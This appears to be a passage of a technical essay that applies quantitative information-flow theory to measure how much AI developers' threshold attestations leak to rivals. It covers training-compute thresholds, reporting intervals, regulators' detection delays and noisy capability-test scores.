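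Leakage should never be negative, which rules out the obvious definition, the observer's entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) reviews an example with three possible secrets that can be adapted to training compute. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 7/8 to 5×10^25 FLOP and 1/16 each to 2×10^26 and 4×10^26. The developer then proves that the run used more than 10^26 FLOP. The two remaining values are equally likely, so the observer's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. By subtraction, the answer leaked −0.33 bits, even though it showed the observer that the value they had confidently favored was wrong.

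Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to using one probability distribution for two purposes. The observer's belief determines its guess, and a separate baseline, the best available knowledge of the truth, determines how good that guess is. After the answer "above", the sensible baseline is the new posterior, and both the old and new beliefs should be judged against it. The old belief leads the observer to guess 5×10^25, which now has no chance of being right, while the new belief leads to a guess with a 1/2 chance. The observer's success therefore rises from 0 to 1/2, whereas under the older definition it falls from 7/8 to 1/2. The same correction to Shannon's measure gives a leakage of 3 bits in this example, which matches −log₂(1/8) in the definition of Chu and colleagues.

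Dynamic leakage is intended for monitors that watch a running system and decide whether to let it continue. Its average over all the answers equals the established figures, so a developer could plan with averages and record leakage with the dynamic measure within the same theory.

### What a rival can use

A rival company rarely needs the exact value. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, extended the theory to observers who profit from a near miss, from part of the secret, or from some property of it. A gain function g(w, x) gives the worth to the observer of making the guess w when the true value is x. The observer picks the guess with the highest expected gain, so its prospects beforehand are

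V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π(x) · g(w, x).

After the answers, V_g is averaged over the posteriors, and the leakage is log₂ of the ratio of that average to V_g before the answers. If the gain is 1 for naming the exact value and 0 for anything else, V_g equals Bayes vulnerability. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends this to gains that depend on the probability of guessing correctly.

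Consider a rival that wants the developer's training compute to within 10%. Number the 128 ranges from 0 to 127, and let a guess w be the midpoint of range w on the logarithmic scale. If the true value lies no more than two ranges away, the guess is off by less than 10%. The gain function is therefore

g(w, x) = 1 if w and x differ by at most 2, and 0 otherwise.

One guess now covers five values. Without any questions, the rival succeeds with probability 5/128, or 3.9%. The first four answers of a binary search raise this to 7.8%, 15.6%, 31% and 62.5%, and the fifth raises it to 100%. The sixth and seventh answers each leak a full bit about the exact value but leak nothing to this rival.

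Another rival wants to know only whether it is behind. Suppose its own largest run used 5.62×10^25 FLOP, which puts 48 of the 128 values below it and 80 above. It guesses "behind" or "not behind" and gains 1 for being right. Before asking any questions, it guesses "behind" and is right with probability 80/128, or 62.5%. This table gives the chance of success for three kinds of rival after one question.

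| Threshold of the question | Wants the exact value | Wants it within 10% | Wants to know if it is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| no question | 0.8% | 3.9% | 62.5% |
| 9.65×10^26 FLOP | 1.6% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.6% | 7.8% | 87.5% |
| 5.62×10^25 FLOP | 1.6% | 7.8% | 100% |

A rival that wants to know whether it is behind learns nothing useful from the top cut, at 9.65×10^26 FLOP, because it would conclude that it is behind after either answer. It would learn what it wants from a question set at its own level of compute. Here that question, at 5.62×10^25 FLOP, has a Shannon leakage of 0.95 bits, slightly less than the median cut. A developer can therefore lose a good deal commercially from one answer that looks harmless in bits.

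Comparing before and after by ratio can make a trivial leak look the same as a serious one. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), describe a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for a thousand users and reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing the whole list rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990. The chance of correctly guessing at least one named user's password rises from 2^−10 to certainty. Both are increases by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, but only the second matters. Additive leakage, the difference V_g after minus V_g before, is close to 0 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

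A difference can also be expressed in money. Suppose a correct verdict on whether it is behind is worth $10 million to the rival and a wrong one is worth nothing. The rival's position is then worth $6.25 million with no questions and $10 million after an answer at its own level, so it should be willing to pay up to $3.75 million for that answer. Differences also work when a wrong decision leads to a loss. Suppose the rival can either do nothing, which gains it 0, or rush out a larger training run, which gains it 1 unit if it is behind and loses it 3 if it is not. With no information it does nothing. After the median cut it rushes if the answer is "above", which happens half the time, so its expected gain rises from 0 to 0.5. A ratio would be meaningless because the starting point is zero.

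### The series as a single channel

Nothing in these definitions requires an answer to be one word long. An observer can treat the whole transcript as one answer, with a column in the channel for every pattern of "above" and "not above" that could occur. For equally likely values and truthful replies, Smith's theorem then gives the min-entropy leakage of the entire series as

log₂ N,

where N is the number of patterns that can actually occur. The seven adaptive questions, with their 128 patterns, therefore leak 7 bits, and seven fixed thresholds, with only eight, leak 3.

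The seven fixed thresholds together leak 3 bits by min-entropy. Each leaks 1 bit alone, but adding these figures gives 7 bits, which overstates the total because the answers overlap. Smith raises the same concern about password checks. Testing whether a password equals a guess leaks 1 bit, and so does testing whether it exceeds the guess. But k equality tests can separate the possible passwords into only k + 1 groups, while k size tests can separate them into 2^k.

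The number of patterns is also the base of a much more general limit. Take any prior, any gain function without negative gains, and any deterministic series with N possible patterns. The observer's expected gain after the series is

Σ_y max_w Σₓ π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x).

Every C(x, y) is 0 or 1. Replacing them all with 1 cannot make the sum smaller, and it turns each of the N terms into V_g(π), the gain before the series. The expected gain after the series is therefore at most N times V_g(π). One yes-or-no answer can at most double any rival's expected gain, and answers on seven fixed thresholds can multiply it by at most eight. The general version, which also covers answers with random errors, is called the Miracle Theorem in the 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues.

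Counting patterns gives only an upper limit on what a series leaks, so a developer who relies on the count won't underestimate the leakage but may overestimate it. For example, one series might use seven fixed thresholds spaced evenly on the logarithmic scale, and another might use seven crowded at the top, each separating out one more of the highest values. Both series have eight patterns and leak 3 bits by min-entropy, but by Shannon's measure the even series leaks 3 bits and the crowded one 0.46. The rival that wants the value within 10% succeeds 31% of the time after the even series and 9.4% after the crowded one.

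### The best questions in the best order

Boreale and Pampaloni give a full account of an observer who plans ahead. Their model has a set of secrets, a set of permitted questions and, for each question, a channel from secrets to answers. Neither the secret nor any question's channel changes over time. A strategy is a rule that takes the answers so far and returns the next question. It can be drawn as a tree with a question at each branching point and an answer on each branch. Binary search, for example, is a tree with one threshold at the top, two on the level below, then four, and so on.

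The attack tree overlays the strategy tree and shows the observer's beliefs at each point instead of the questions. The root holds the prior, and each branch carries the probability of its answer. A strategy's leakage is the uncertainty at the root minus the average uncertainty at the end points, weighted by the probability of reaching each one.

The model works with any measure of uncertainty that is continuous and concave. Concavity means that if a coin toss decides which of two distributions the secret comes from, someone who has not seen the coin is at least as uncertain, on average, as someone who has. Shannon entropy, guessing entropy and the variance of a number all qualify. Min-entropy does not, so Boreale and Pampaloni use the probability that one guess is wrong, 1 − V, which carries the same information.

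With a limited number of questions, the observer has to weigh what a question yields now against the openings it leaves for later. Write L_k(π) for the most that an observer with beliefs π can learn from k more questions, averaged over the answers, and I_a(π) for what question a yields by itself. Then L₀ = 0 and

L_k(π) = max over a of [ I_a(π) + Σ_y p_a(y) · L_{k−1}(π after answer y) ].

This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning a sequence of decisions. One solves it backwards, starting with the last question.

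The example of 128 values shows why the choice of a first question should take later questions into account. Suppose the observer has two questions and cares about one-guess success. The median cut and the top cut are equally good as a first question, since either raises the chance of success by 1/128, but they differ in how much the second question can add. After the median cut, 64 values remain, and another cut raises the chance from 1/64 to 2/64, a gain of 2/128. After the top cut, an answer of "above" leaves nothing to learn. If the answer is "not above", another cut raises the chance from 1/127 to 2/127, a gain of 1/128 when weighted by the probability of that answer. The total gain is therefore 3/128 with the median cut first and 2/128 with the top cut first. With only two questions, several other first cuts would do as well as the median, but with seven the observer must halve the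 values every time to be sure of the value.

Solving the equation by brute force soon becomes impractical. Boreale and Pampaloni bound the number of points to examine by (number of possible answers × number of available questions)^(k+1), where k is the number of questions asked. For two answers, 127 thresholds and seven questions asked, that is more than 10^19. When the available questions are given as a compact formula rather than a list, deciding whether any of them leaks anything is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. Threshold questions are easier to handle because truthful answers always leave an unbroken range of possible values. There are only 8,256 such ranges among 128 values, so an ordinary computer can work out the best plan under any prior in moments. A developer could do the same calculation to find out what a skilful observer would ask next.

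Their first result on observers who must fix all their questions in advance is the equality already mentioned, that such an observer can eventually learn as much as an adaptive one. This follows from what they call indistinguishability. Two secrets are indistinguishable if, for every permitted question, each answer is as likely under one secret as under the other. This sorts the secrets into classes, and no strategy, however long, can reveal more than which class the secret belongs to. If answers are truthful, asking every permitted question once reveals exactly that. If answers contain random errors, repeating all the questions forever in a fixed rotation approaches the same limit.

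For threshold attestations, the classes are the bins between permitted thresholds. An observer who may ask about only three thresholds can learn at most which of the four bins holds the value, however many times it asks.

The other part bounds how many questions an observer needs if they must all be fixed in advance. Suppose an adaptive strategy asks k questions and its tree contains r different questions. An observer can do at least as well by asking each of those r questions k times, which takes r × k questions in total. If the answers are truthful, repeats add nothing and r questions are enough. For the seven-question search of 128 values, r is 127.

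An example with envelopes comes close to the limit for truthful answers. One of N envelopes contains a secret bit, and every other envelope contains a note identifying that envelope. An adaptive observer needs to open at most two, while one that has to choose beforehand may need to open N − 1. The gap is small in another example, where an attacker tries to pick out one person in a hospital table of ten patients by asking about postcode, age and discharge date. One two-question adaptive strategy leaks 2.45 bits, and asking all three questions leaks 2.92. A cap on the number of questions would therefore meaningfully hinder someone searching among 127 thresholds, but would hardly hinder someone with only three questions to ask.

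### Doing without a prior

Each of these figures except the ceiling N depends on the observer's prior, which a developer can seldom estimate well. That prior is what the observer believes, which may differ from both the truth and the developer's own beliefs. For example, if the observer thinks all 128 values are equally likely, either answer to the median cut leaks 1 bit. If the observer is already 90% sure that the run was below 10^26 FLOP, "not above" leaks 0.15 bits and "above" leaks 3.3 bits.

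A prior built from industry-wide figures also may not fit a particular company. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)* (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017) makes this point about passwords. A list of stolen passwords shows how common each one is in the population, but individual users follow habits, such as including their year of birth, and an attacker who knows the habit can guess much faster. The paper's simplest example has two possible passwords. In one population, half the users always choose the first and half always choose the second. In another, every user chooses by tossing a coin. The overall frequencies are identical, but an attacker who learns a user's habit is certain of the password in the first population and still has to guess in the second. Developers may have habits too. If some always train just below a legal threshold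 and others ignore it, an observer who knows which kind of developer it faces has a much better prior than the industry-wide figures provide.

A channel's capacity is the most it can leak under any prior, so it doesn't depend on which prior is correct. For deterministic channels, the Shannon and min-entropy capacities are both log₂ N, where N is the number of possible patterns of answers. A developer can therefore calculate them from the list of questions alone. Min-entropy leakage always reaches capacity when all values are equally likely, while Shannon leakage reaches it when the prior makes every pattern of answers equally likely.

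Capacity also limits what an observer can infer about quantities other than the one attested. If the developer's budget is related to its training compute, attestations about compute will leak information about the budget. Alvim and colleagues prove in the 2014 paper that this leakage cannot exceed the capacity of the channel, however the two quantities are related.

The weakness of capacity is that it limits only the factor by which an observer's chance of guessing the value can improve, whatever that chance was at the start. Doubling matters little if the chance was 1/128, but it gives certainty if the chance was one half. Capacity can instead be defined as the largest possible increase in the chance that a single guess is right. Boreale and Pampaloni's formula for this is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes of indistinguishable values. A single threshold creates two classes, so its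 capacity is one half. An observer that had narrowed the value to two candidates, one on each side of the threshold, would go from an even chance to certainty with one answer, so the guarantee is accurate but gives the developer little reassurance.

Some comparisons need neither a prior nor a gain function. Suppose one scheme reports whether a run is above 10^26 FLOP, and another reports which of three bins it falls in, with boundaries at 5×10^25 and 10^26. Anyone with the three-bin report could work out the two-way answer, so the two-way scheme can never leak more, to any observer. The Coriaceous Theorem, which the 2014 paper cites from earlier work, establishes that the converse also holds. If one scheme never leaks more than another under any prior and any gain function, its output can be obtained by processing the other's output. Neither a single threshold at 5×10^25 nor a single threshold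 at 10^26 passes this test against the other, since neither answer always determines the other. Some rivals would learn more from the first and others from the second, so a developer choosing between them has to decide which rivals it is worried about.

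## Repeating an attestation while the value changes

An observer can't search for a hidden value that never changes if the developer answers questions about only one threshold, because every later answer repeats the first. But the compute of a company's largest training run tends to grow, so an observer can wait for it to pass the threshold. The date on which the answer changes from "not above" to "above" then reveals the value.

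### The month in which the answer changes

Suppose a developer's largest run used 10^25 FLOP and this figure grows steadily by a factor of four a year, or 4^(1/12) ≈ 1.12 a month. The developer attests once a month against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first nineteen answers are "not above", and the twentieth is "above". The value was at most 10^26 FLOP at the nineteenth report and has grown by about 12% since, so an observer who knows the growth rate can tell that it is now between 10^26 and 1.12×10^26 FLOP.

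In general, if the value grows by a factor g each year and the reports are d years apart, then on the date of the first "above"

T < value ≤ T · g^d,

where T is the threshold. The uncertainty at the crossing equals the growth over one reporting interval. Moving the threshold changes when the observer finds the value, but not how precisely.

Repeatedly asking whether a growing value is above a fixed threshold T is equivalent to asking whether its starting value is above a series of falling thresholds. If the value starts at v and grows 12% a month, the report after m months shows whether v × 1.12^m is above T, or equivalently whether v is above T / 1.12^m. Twenty monthly reports therefore act like twenty thresholds fixed in advance, each 11% below the one before. In the example, they place the starting value between 0.99×10^25 and 1.11×10^25 FLOP. An observer who initially knew only that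 it was between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP would have needed at most 40 months to locate it this precisely, without choosing any thresholds.

The leakage is very uneven over time. If the observer's initial belief is uniform over that range on a logarithmic scale, the nineteen "not above" answers leak 0.9 bits in total, and the twentieth answer leaks 4.4 bits. A developer that checked its losses each month would see almost no leakage until the month when most of it occurred.

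The observer needs only a rough estimate of the growth rate. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Annual growth of fourfold, fivefold and sixfold is equivalent to monthly growth of 12%, 14% and 16%, so the choice among them hardly matters when the value crosses the threshold. There are also estimates for single companies, but they measure spending rather than run size. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

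Smooth growth is a stronger assumption, because a company's largest run stays the same size until a bigger one finishes. If a new record comes every six months, fourfold annual growth makes each record twice the size of the last, and a change in the answer shows only that the new record lies between T and 2T. Monthly reports would then date the new run to within a month but reveal no more about its size than half-yearly reports.

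### Two crossings within one run

Within a single run the total does rise smoothly, because the chips add to it every second. With a running compute counter, of the kind that one 2026 proposal describes, a developer could attest while training was still under way. Suppose that a run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 20 and 2×10^25 on day 40. The cluster did 10^25 operations in 20 days, or 1,728,000 seconds, so its average speed was

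10^25 / 1,728,000 = 5.8×10^18 FLOP per second.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs reach only part of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If that part, the utilisation, is 40%, the cluster has

5.8×10^18 / (0.4 × 9.9×10^14) ≈ 14,600 chips.

At 30% utilisation the same speed would take 19,500 chips, and at 50% it would take 11,700. A rival that cares about the developer's schedule doesn't need to know the number or type of chips, since the speed is enough to forecast that the run will pass 10^26 FLOP on day 200 if it goes on that long.

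Less frequent reports make the crossing dates less precise. With weekly reports, the observer first sees "above" for the lower threshold on day 21 and for the higher one on day 42, so the crossings could have been 14 to 28 days apart. An observer who knows when the run began can narrow this range. At a constant speed, the run takes exactly twice as long to reach the second threshold as the first, which rules out many pairs of dates. The table gives the possible number of chips at 40% utilisation.

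| Time between reports | Time between crossings | Chips, start date unknown | Chips, start date known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19 to 21 days | 13,900 to 15,400 | 14,600 to 15,000 |
| 7 days | 14 to 28 days | 10,400 to 20,900 | 13,900 to 16,700 |
| 30 days | up to 60 days | at least 4,900 | 9,700 to 19,500 |

When reports are daily, nearly all of the error comes from utilisation. The observer learns little about the cluster if reports are monthly and give no start date.

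The last column is accurate only if the speed is constant, and it may not be. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips mid-run. Two crossings give only the average speed between them, so it would take a third to show whether the cluster had grown.

### What an observer can learn about a changing secret

The theory of changing secrets dates from 2014, when Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues published *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*. At each step of their model, a rule produces the current secret, possibly from everything that has happened so far. The observer then chooses an input and sees an output. The observer can stop watching at any step and act on what it knows, and a gain function sets the value of that action.

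The gain function also specifies which secret the observer wants: the current value, the value at a past date, the entire history, or the rule that produces the values. Leaking each of these harms an AI developer differently. The current value helps a rival judge the next model, and a past value helps it estimate what an earlier model cost. A rival that learns the rule can predict next year's values, even if the developer has stopped answering by then.

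Suppose a developer attests every month whether a value exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether it exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and the two answers change 20 months apart. The value crossed the two thresholds between 19 and 21 months apart, so it grows by a factor of between 3.7 and 4.3 a year. The developer then refuses further questions. If growth stays steady, then a year after the last answer the observer can still place the value between 3.7×10^26 and 4.8×10^26 FLOP, with the upper bound 30% above the lower. After two years, the upper bound is 49% above the lower.

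Mardziel and colleagues tested their model on a scenario in which a drug dealer hides a stash from the police. In the basic version there are eight hiding places. The police watch one place at each step, learn whether the stash is there, and eventually raid one. If the stash never moves, each stakeout adds 1/8 to the chance of a successful raid, so after seven the police are certain of its location. If it moves to a random place every four steps, their chance drops after each move, which shows that uncertainty about a changing secret can rise again.

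That protection is weaker against police who can choose when to raid, because they can go on watching until they see the stash. Suppose they must raid by step 5 and have watched three wrong places by step 3. Raiding at once would succeed one time in five. The stash moves at step 4, which makes everything they know useless, and yet they should wait. A single stakeout after the move finds the stash with probability 1/8, and otherwise leaves a guess among seven places:

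1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4.

Mardziel and colleagues prove that an observer that can choose when to act never does worse, on average, when it has more time. A rival watching monthly attestations can likewise delay a costly decision until the answer changes, so what it knows in a typical month does not reliably indicate how much it can gain.

Charging for each observation gives only limited protection. In another version, a successful raid is worth 1 to the police, a mistaken one costs them 1, and each stakeout costs c. Their expected gain can't exceed 1 − 7c however long they watch, so they don't watch at all if c is above 1/7. If c is below 1/7, they keep watching until they find the stash, and the charge reduces their gain without protecting the dealer. A fee for attestations could fail to protect a developer in the same way.

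### Changes that give the rule away

In the most surprising experiment, a stash is easier to find the more often it moves. Five buildings have 24 floors each, and each of 24 gangs owns one floor, the same one in every building. The stash belongs to one gang, which moves it from building to building in its own fixed order. The police know every gang's order but not which gang owns the stash. At each step they have a 50% chance of seeing which building it is in, but they never see the floor.

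If the stash never moved, the police could watch forever and still have to guess among 24 floors. From each move they learn part of the order in which the gang moves it, and that order identifies the gang and therefore the floor. If they saw the building every time, they would need four times as many observations as there are steps between moves, or 4 if the stash moved at every step and 20 if it moved at every fifth.

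A developer that trains often and follows a pattern is in a similar position, because each new run it attests to gives an observer another sample of its habits. As with the password habits that Alvim and colleagues studied, a habit protects the developer only until repeated answers reveal it, while truly random choices stay hard to predict.

Companies sometimes publish such patterns themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with curves of pretraining loss over time, which Kaplan discusses.

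### When old answers stop being useful

An observer of a changing value has to adjust its beliefs twice, once for each answer and once for what may have happened since. Let π be its belief after the latest answer, and let M(x, x′) be the probability that a value x will have become x′ by the next report. Its belief just before that report is

π′(x′) = Σₓ π(x) · M(x, x′).

Bayes' rule then applies to the new answer as before. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes over time and produces observable signals.

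How quickly an old answer becomes less informative depends on M. Suppose the observer has just located a value between T and 1.12T. If it knows that the value will grow exactly fourfold in the coming year, it will end the year with a range of 4T to 4.48T, still 12% wide. If growth could be anywhere from fourfold to sixfold, the range will be 68% wide. If growth could be anywhere from zero to sixteenfold, the top of the range will be about 18 times the bottom, and the year-old answer will provide little more than a lower bound.

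Jumps of this kind happen in both directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it was concentrating on the later stages of training. An observer who extrapolated from OpenAI's past growth in training compute would have guessed much too high for GPT-5.

How long an answer stays true also depends on what the attestation covers. If it covers the developer's latest model, either answer can go out of date, since the next model may be larger or smaller. If it covers the largest run so far, "not above" can go out of date but "above" can't. If it covers one finished run, neither answer can, because that run's compute is fixed. A developer's future runs may therefore be hard to predict, but that doesn't make its past runs any less exposed.

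New answers can even expose old values. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one-letter passwords, A, B or C, all equally likely. Two users have to choose new passwords. Lax picks any of the three letters at random, possibly the old one again, and Strict picks at random between the two letters that differ from the old one. Someone looking over each user's shoulder then learns one letter that is not the new password.

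The harm to the new passwords is the same, but only Strict's old password becomes less safe. Suppose the letter seen is C. Strict's new password is then A or B, with equal probability. If it is A, the old one was B or C, and if it is B, the old one was A or C. The old password was therefore C with probability 1/2, up from 1/3. This matters if Strict still uses the old password for another account.

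The difference arises because Strict's new password depends on the old one, and a company's training runs usually depend on each other too. The dependence is strongest when the attestation is about the largest run so far. A proof in December that this run used at most 10^26 FLOP also proves that every earlier run used at most that much, including any the developer had declined to answer about at the time.

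### Slower reports and later alarms

A developer can reveal less by reporting less often, and the rule for the crossing shows what the regulator loses as a result. When the first "above" arrives, the value may have crossed the threshold up to one interval earlier, and neither the observer nor the regulator knows how far past it the value is. The amount the value can grow in one interval therefore measures both the developer's privacy and the largest overshoot that can go unreported. The figures below are for a value that grows smoothly, fourfold a year.

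| Time between reports | Width of the range at the crossing, and largest overshoot | Longest wait for "above" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.7% | 1 week |
| 1 month | 12% | 1 month |
| 3 months | 41% | 3 months |
| 6 months | 100% | 6 months |
| 1 year | 300% | 1 year |

Any reporting interval involves a trade-off between leakage and delay. Quarterly reports seem a reasonable compromise for a paperwork requirement, but they would often come too late for a rule meant to stop a dangerous run, since many runs could pass the threshold and finish between two reports.

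If the developer reports only when a run ends, the regulator doesn't see when the run crosses each threshold and can't calculate the cluster's speed directly from those times. But the regulator also learns of the crossings later. In the example with 14,600 chips, a run of 90 days would finish at 4.5×10^25 FLOP, and the regulator would learn that the run had passed 10^25 only 70 days after it did. The delay grows with the length of the run, and Epoch AI estimates that training times have been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and that runs stop making economic sense at about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Over 8.6 months the same cluster would reach 1.3×10^26 FLOP, thirteen times the threshold, before the developer had to tell anyone outside. The developer could also delay the report by prolonging the run.

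End-of-run reports don't hide the speed completely either. If an observer knows that the run took 90 days, and attestations put its total between 4 and 5×10^25 FLOP, they can infer that the cluster had between 13,000 and 16,200 chips, assuming 40% utilisation. That is a better estimate than weekly crossings gave without a start date. To protect the cluster's size, the developer would have to keep the run's dates private or use coarser thresholds. It could also send the report on a fixed calendar date instead of the day the run ends, though this would delay it somewhat further.

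A period-maximum claim gives one answer for a whole period, such as "no training run in 2026 used more than 10^26 FLOP". It doesn't show which run was largest, how many there were or when they happened. It is also harder to evade than a yearly report on the latest model, because a developer can't train a large model in spring and a small one in autumn, then attest only to the small one. For a figure that can only rise, such as the largest run so far, a yearly maximum and a year-end report give the same answer. With either, a run that passes the threshold in January may go unreported until the following January.

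Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train also covers a period, but it is weaker than a limit on the maximum. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if the company's largest models had used more. A regulator enforcing a threshold would need a claim about all of the models.

Period claims leak more when the periods partly overlap. Suppose a developer makes claims to one regulator for calendar years and to another for years running from July to June, and its runs first pass the threshold in March 2027. The claim for 2026 is "not above", and the claim for July 2026 to June 2027 is "above". Together they date the crossing to the first half of 2027. That halves the interval, which cuts the width of the range from 300% to 100% if growth is a smooth fourfold annual rate. To preserve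 the protection of a yearly claim, the two regulators have to use the same 12-month period.

Delaying release makes the answers older without changing them. If a developer attests every month but the answers come out six months later, a crossing can go unnoticed for seven months, by which time a value growing fourfold a year may be 2.2 times the threshold. How well the delay hides the current value depends on how predictable the developer is. An observer who knows the growth rate can double the old figure to get the current one, to within the same 12%. If growth could be anywhere from fourfold to sixfold a year, the range widens only to 37%. If the developer's next run could be almost any size, the observer still learns the past value but can infer little about the current one.

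The delay could apply only to the public, including rivals, who would receive each answer six months after the regulator does. The regulator would receive answers immediately and so get the alarm within a month. But it would also learn everything that monthly attestations can reveal, so the developer would be relying on it to keep the answers and their dates confidential.

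## Capability scores that vary from test to test

A finished training run has one exact compute total, but a developer can only estimate what a model can do. Suppose a threshold is set on the share of tasks of a certain kind that a model completes successfully. No test contains every such task, so the tester draws a few hundred and scores the model on those. A different set of tasks would give a slightly different score, so a model close to the threshold can score above it on one test and below it on the next. An observer who is told many times whether the model scored above or below the threshold can work out how close it is, even if neither the model nor the threshold changes.

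### How often a model crosses the line by luck

Suppose a model succeeds at 62% of all tasks of the relevant kind, and the line is at 65%. The tester draws 400 fresh tasks at random. On average the model will succeed at 248 of them, and it needs more than 260 to score above the line. If p is the true success rate, n the number of tasks and L the line, the score varies around p with a standard deviation of

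σ = √( p · (1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.62 × 0.38 / 400 ) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The line is 1.24 standard deviations above the true rate, so the chance of passing, meaning a score above the line, is

r = Φ( (p − L) / σ ) = Φ(−1.24) ≈ 11%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. The bell curve is an approximation. An exact count gives about 10%, or 12% if a score of exactly 260 also counts as a pass.

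The chance of passing changes quickly near the line:

| True success rate | Chance of scoring above 65% |
|---|---|
| 56% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 2% |
| 62% | 11% |
| 64% | 34% |
| 65% | 50% |
| 66% | 66% |
| 68% | 90% |
| 70% | 99% |

An observer can read this table backwards. If the model passes 11 of 100 fresh tests, the true rate is about

L + σ · Φ⁻¹(0.11) = 0.65 − 0.024 × 1.23 = 0.62,

with a 95% interval from 61.3% to 62.8%. A single published score would have left an uncertainty of almost five points either way. Even two tests tell an observer a good deal if they disagree. Someone who began with no idea of the true rate could conclude from one "above" and one "not above" that it probably lies within about four points of the line.

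Engineers use the same effect deliberately. A one-bit sensor reports only whether a voltage is above a fixed reference. If the reference is 0.65 volts and the input a steady 0.62, the sensor outputs 0 forever, and nobody can tell 0.62 from 0.3. In a technique called dithering, engineers add a small random voltage to the input, so that the sensor sometimes outputs 1. The proportion of 1s then reveals the level. In a capability test, the random choice of tasks supplies the noise without anyone intending it. (Noise that a developer adds on purpose, to hide a value, works differently.)

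With noiseless answers, a single threshold divides the possible values into two classes, and an observer cannot distinguish values within the same class. With noise, every true rate has its own pass rate, so repeated tests can eventually distinguish any two true rates. Suppose an observer knows that the true rate is either 60% or 62%. Noiseless answers about the 65% threshold would never show which it is, but 50 fresh tests would produce about one pass if the rate is 60% and about five if it is 62%. However, noise makes a single answer less informative when the candidate rates lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If the rate is equally likely to be 62% or 68%, a noiseless answer leaks 1 bit and a 400-task test leaks about half a bit.

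How much repetition reveals depends on the length of the test. These figures are again for a true rate of 62% and a threshold of 65%.

| Tasks per test | Chance of scoring above the line | What 100 fresh tests would typically reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32% | the true rate to within 1.6 points |
| 400 | 11% | the true rate to within 0.8 points |
| 4,000 | 0.005% | only that the rate is probably below 63.6% |

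So a longer test gives a more reliable verdict and, in this example, reveals less when someone repeats it. It reveals less only if the threshold stays fixed, because a verifier who could choose a new threshold each time would learn more from the longer test.

### Keeping one result

Repeating a question reveals nothing new if the developer runs the test once and keeps the result. If it commits to a score of 251 out of 400, every answer about the 65% threshold is "not above", and answers after the first leak 0 bits. Questions about other thresholds would still narrow down the stored score, and nine well-chosen ones would be enough to identify it among the 401 possibilities. Even the exact score would leave the true rate uncertain by almost five percentage points either way.

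Running the model again on the same 400 tasks is an intermediate case, since language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the model always succeeds at 200 of the tasks, always fails at 104, and has an even chance of succeeding at each of the other 96. Its average is still 248, but the standard deviation falls from 2.4 points to 1.2, and it scores above the line in fewer than 1% of reruns. Many reruns would reveal its average on these tasks, which may differ from its average on tasks in general.

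A developer may want fresh tests so that it can report only the lowest score. A model with a true rate of 68% scores at or below the threshold in one test out of ten, so a developer who ran ten tests would have a 65% chance of getting at least one score that let it attest "not above". A verifier can prevent this by requiring the developer to commit to a test before running it and accepting only that result.

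### Refusals, retries and tools

How a tester runs and scores a test can affect the result more than chance does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safety testing of a model released in September 2026, gives examples from biology. OpenAI compares the model's scores on four tests with thresholds based on expert performance. Because safety training makes the model decline some questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculates an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes.

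| Subject of the test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit lab knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On tacit knowledge, the adjustment moves the model from 17 points below the threshold to 10 points above it. This 27-point change is much larger than the standard deviation of about 6 points that comes from drawing 60 questions at random. An attestation of "not above 80%" would be true under one scoring rule and false under the other, so the developer has to state its scoring rule along with its answer.

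A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges on a test of analysing compiled programs without their source code, with four tries at each. If the model with a 62% success rate had that same chance of solving every task, four independent tries at each would raise its score to 1 − 0.38⁴, or about 98%.

Different test suites can also give different answers about the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports success rates on challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real systems. The rates were 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. On longer simulated attacks, the rate was 59%. If the threshold were 50%, the model would be above it on the easy challenges and the simulated attacks but not on the medium or hard challenges.

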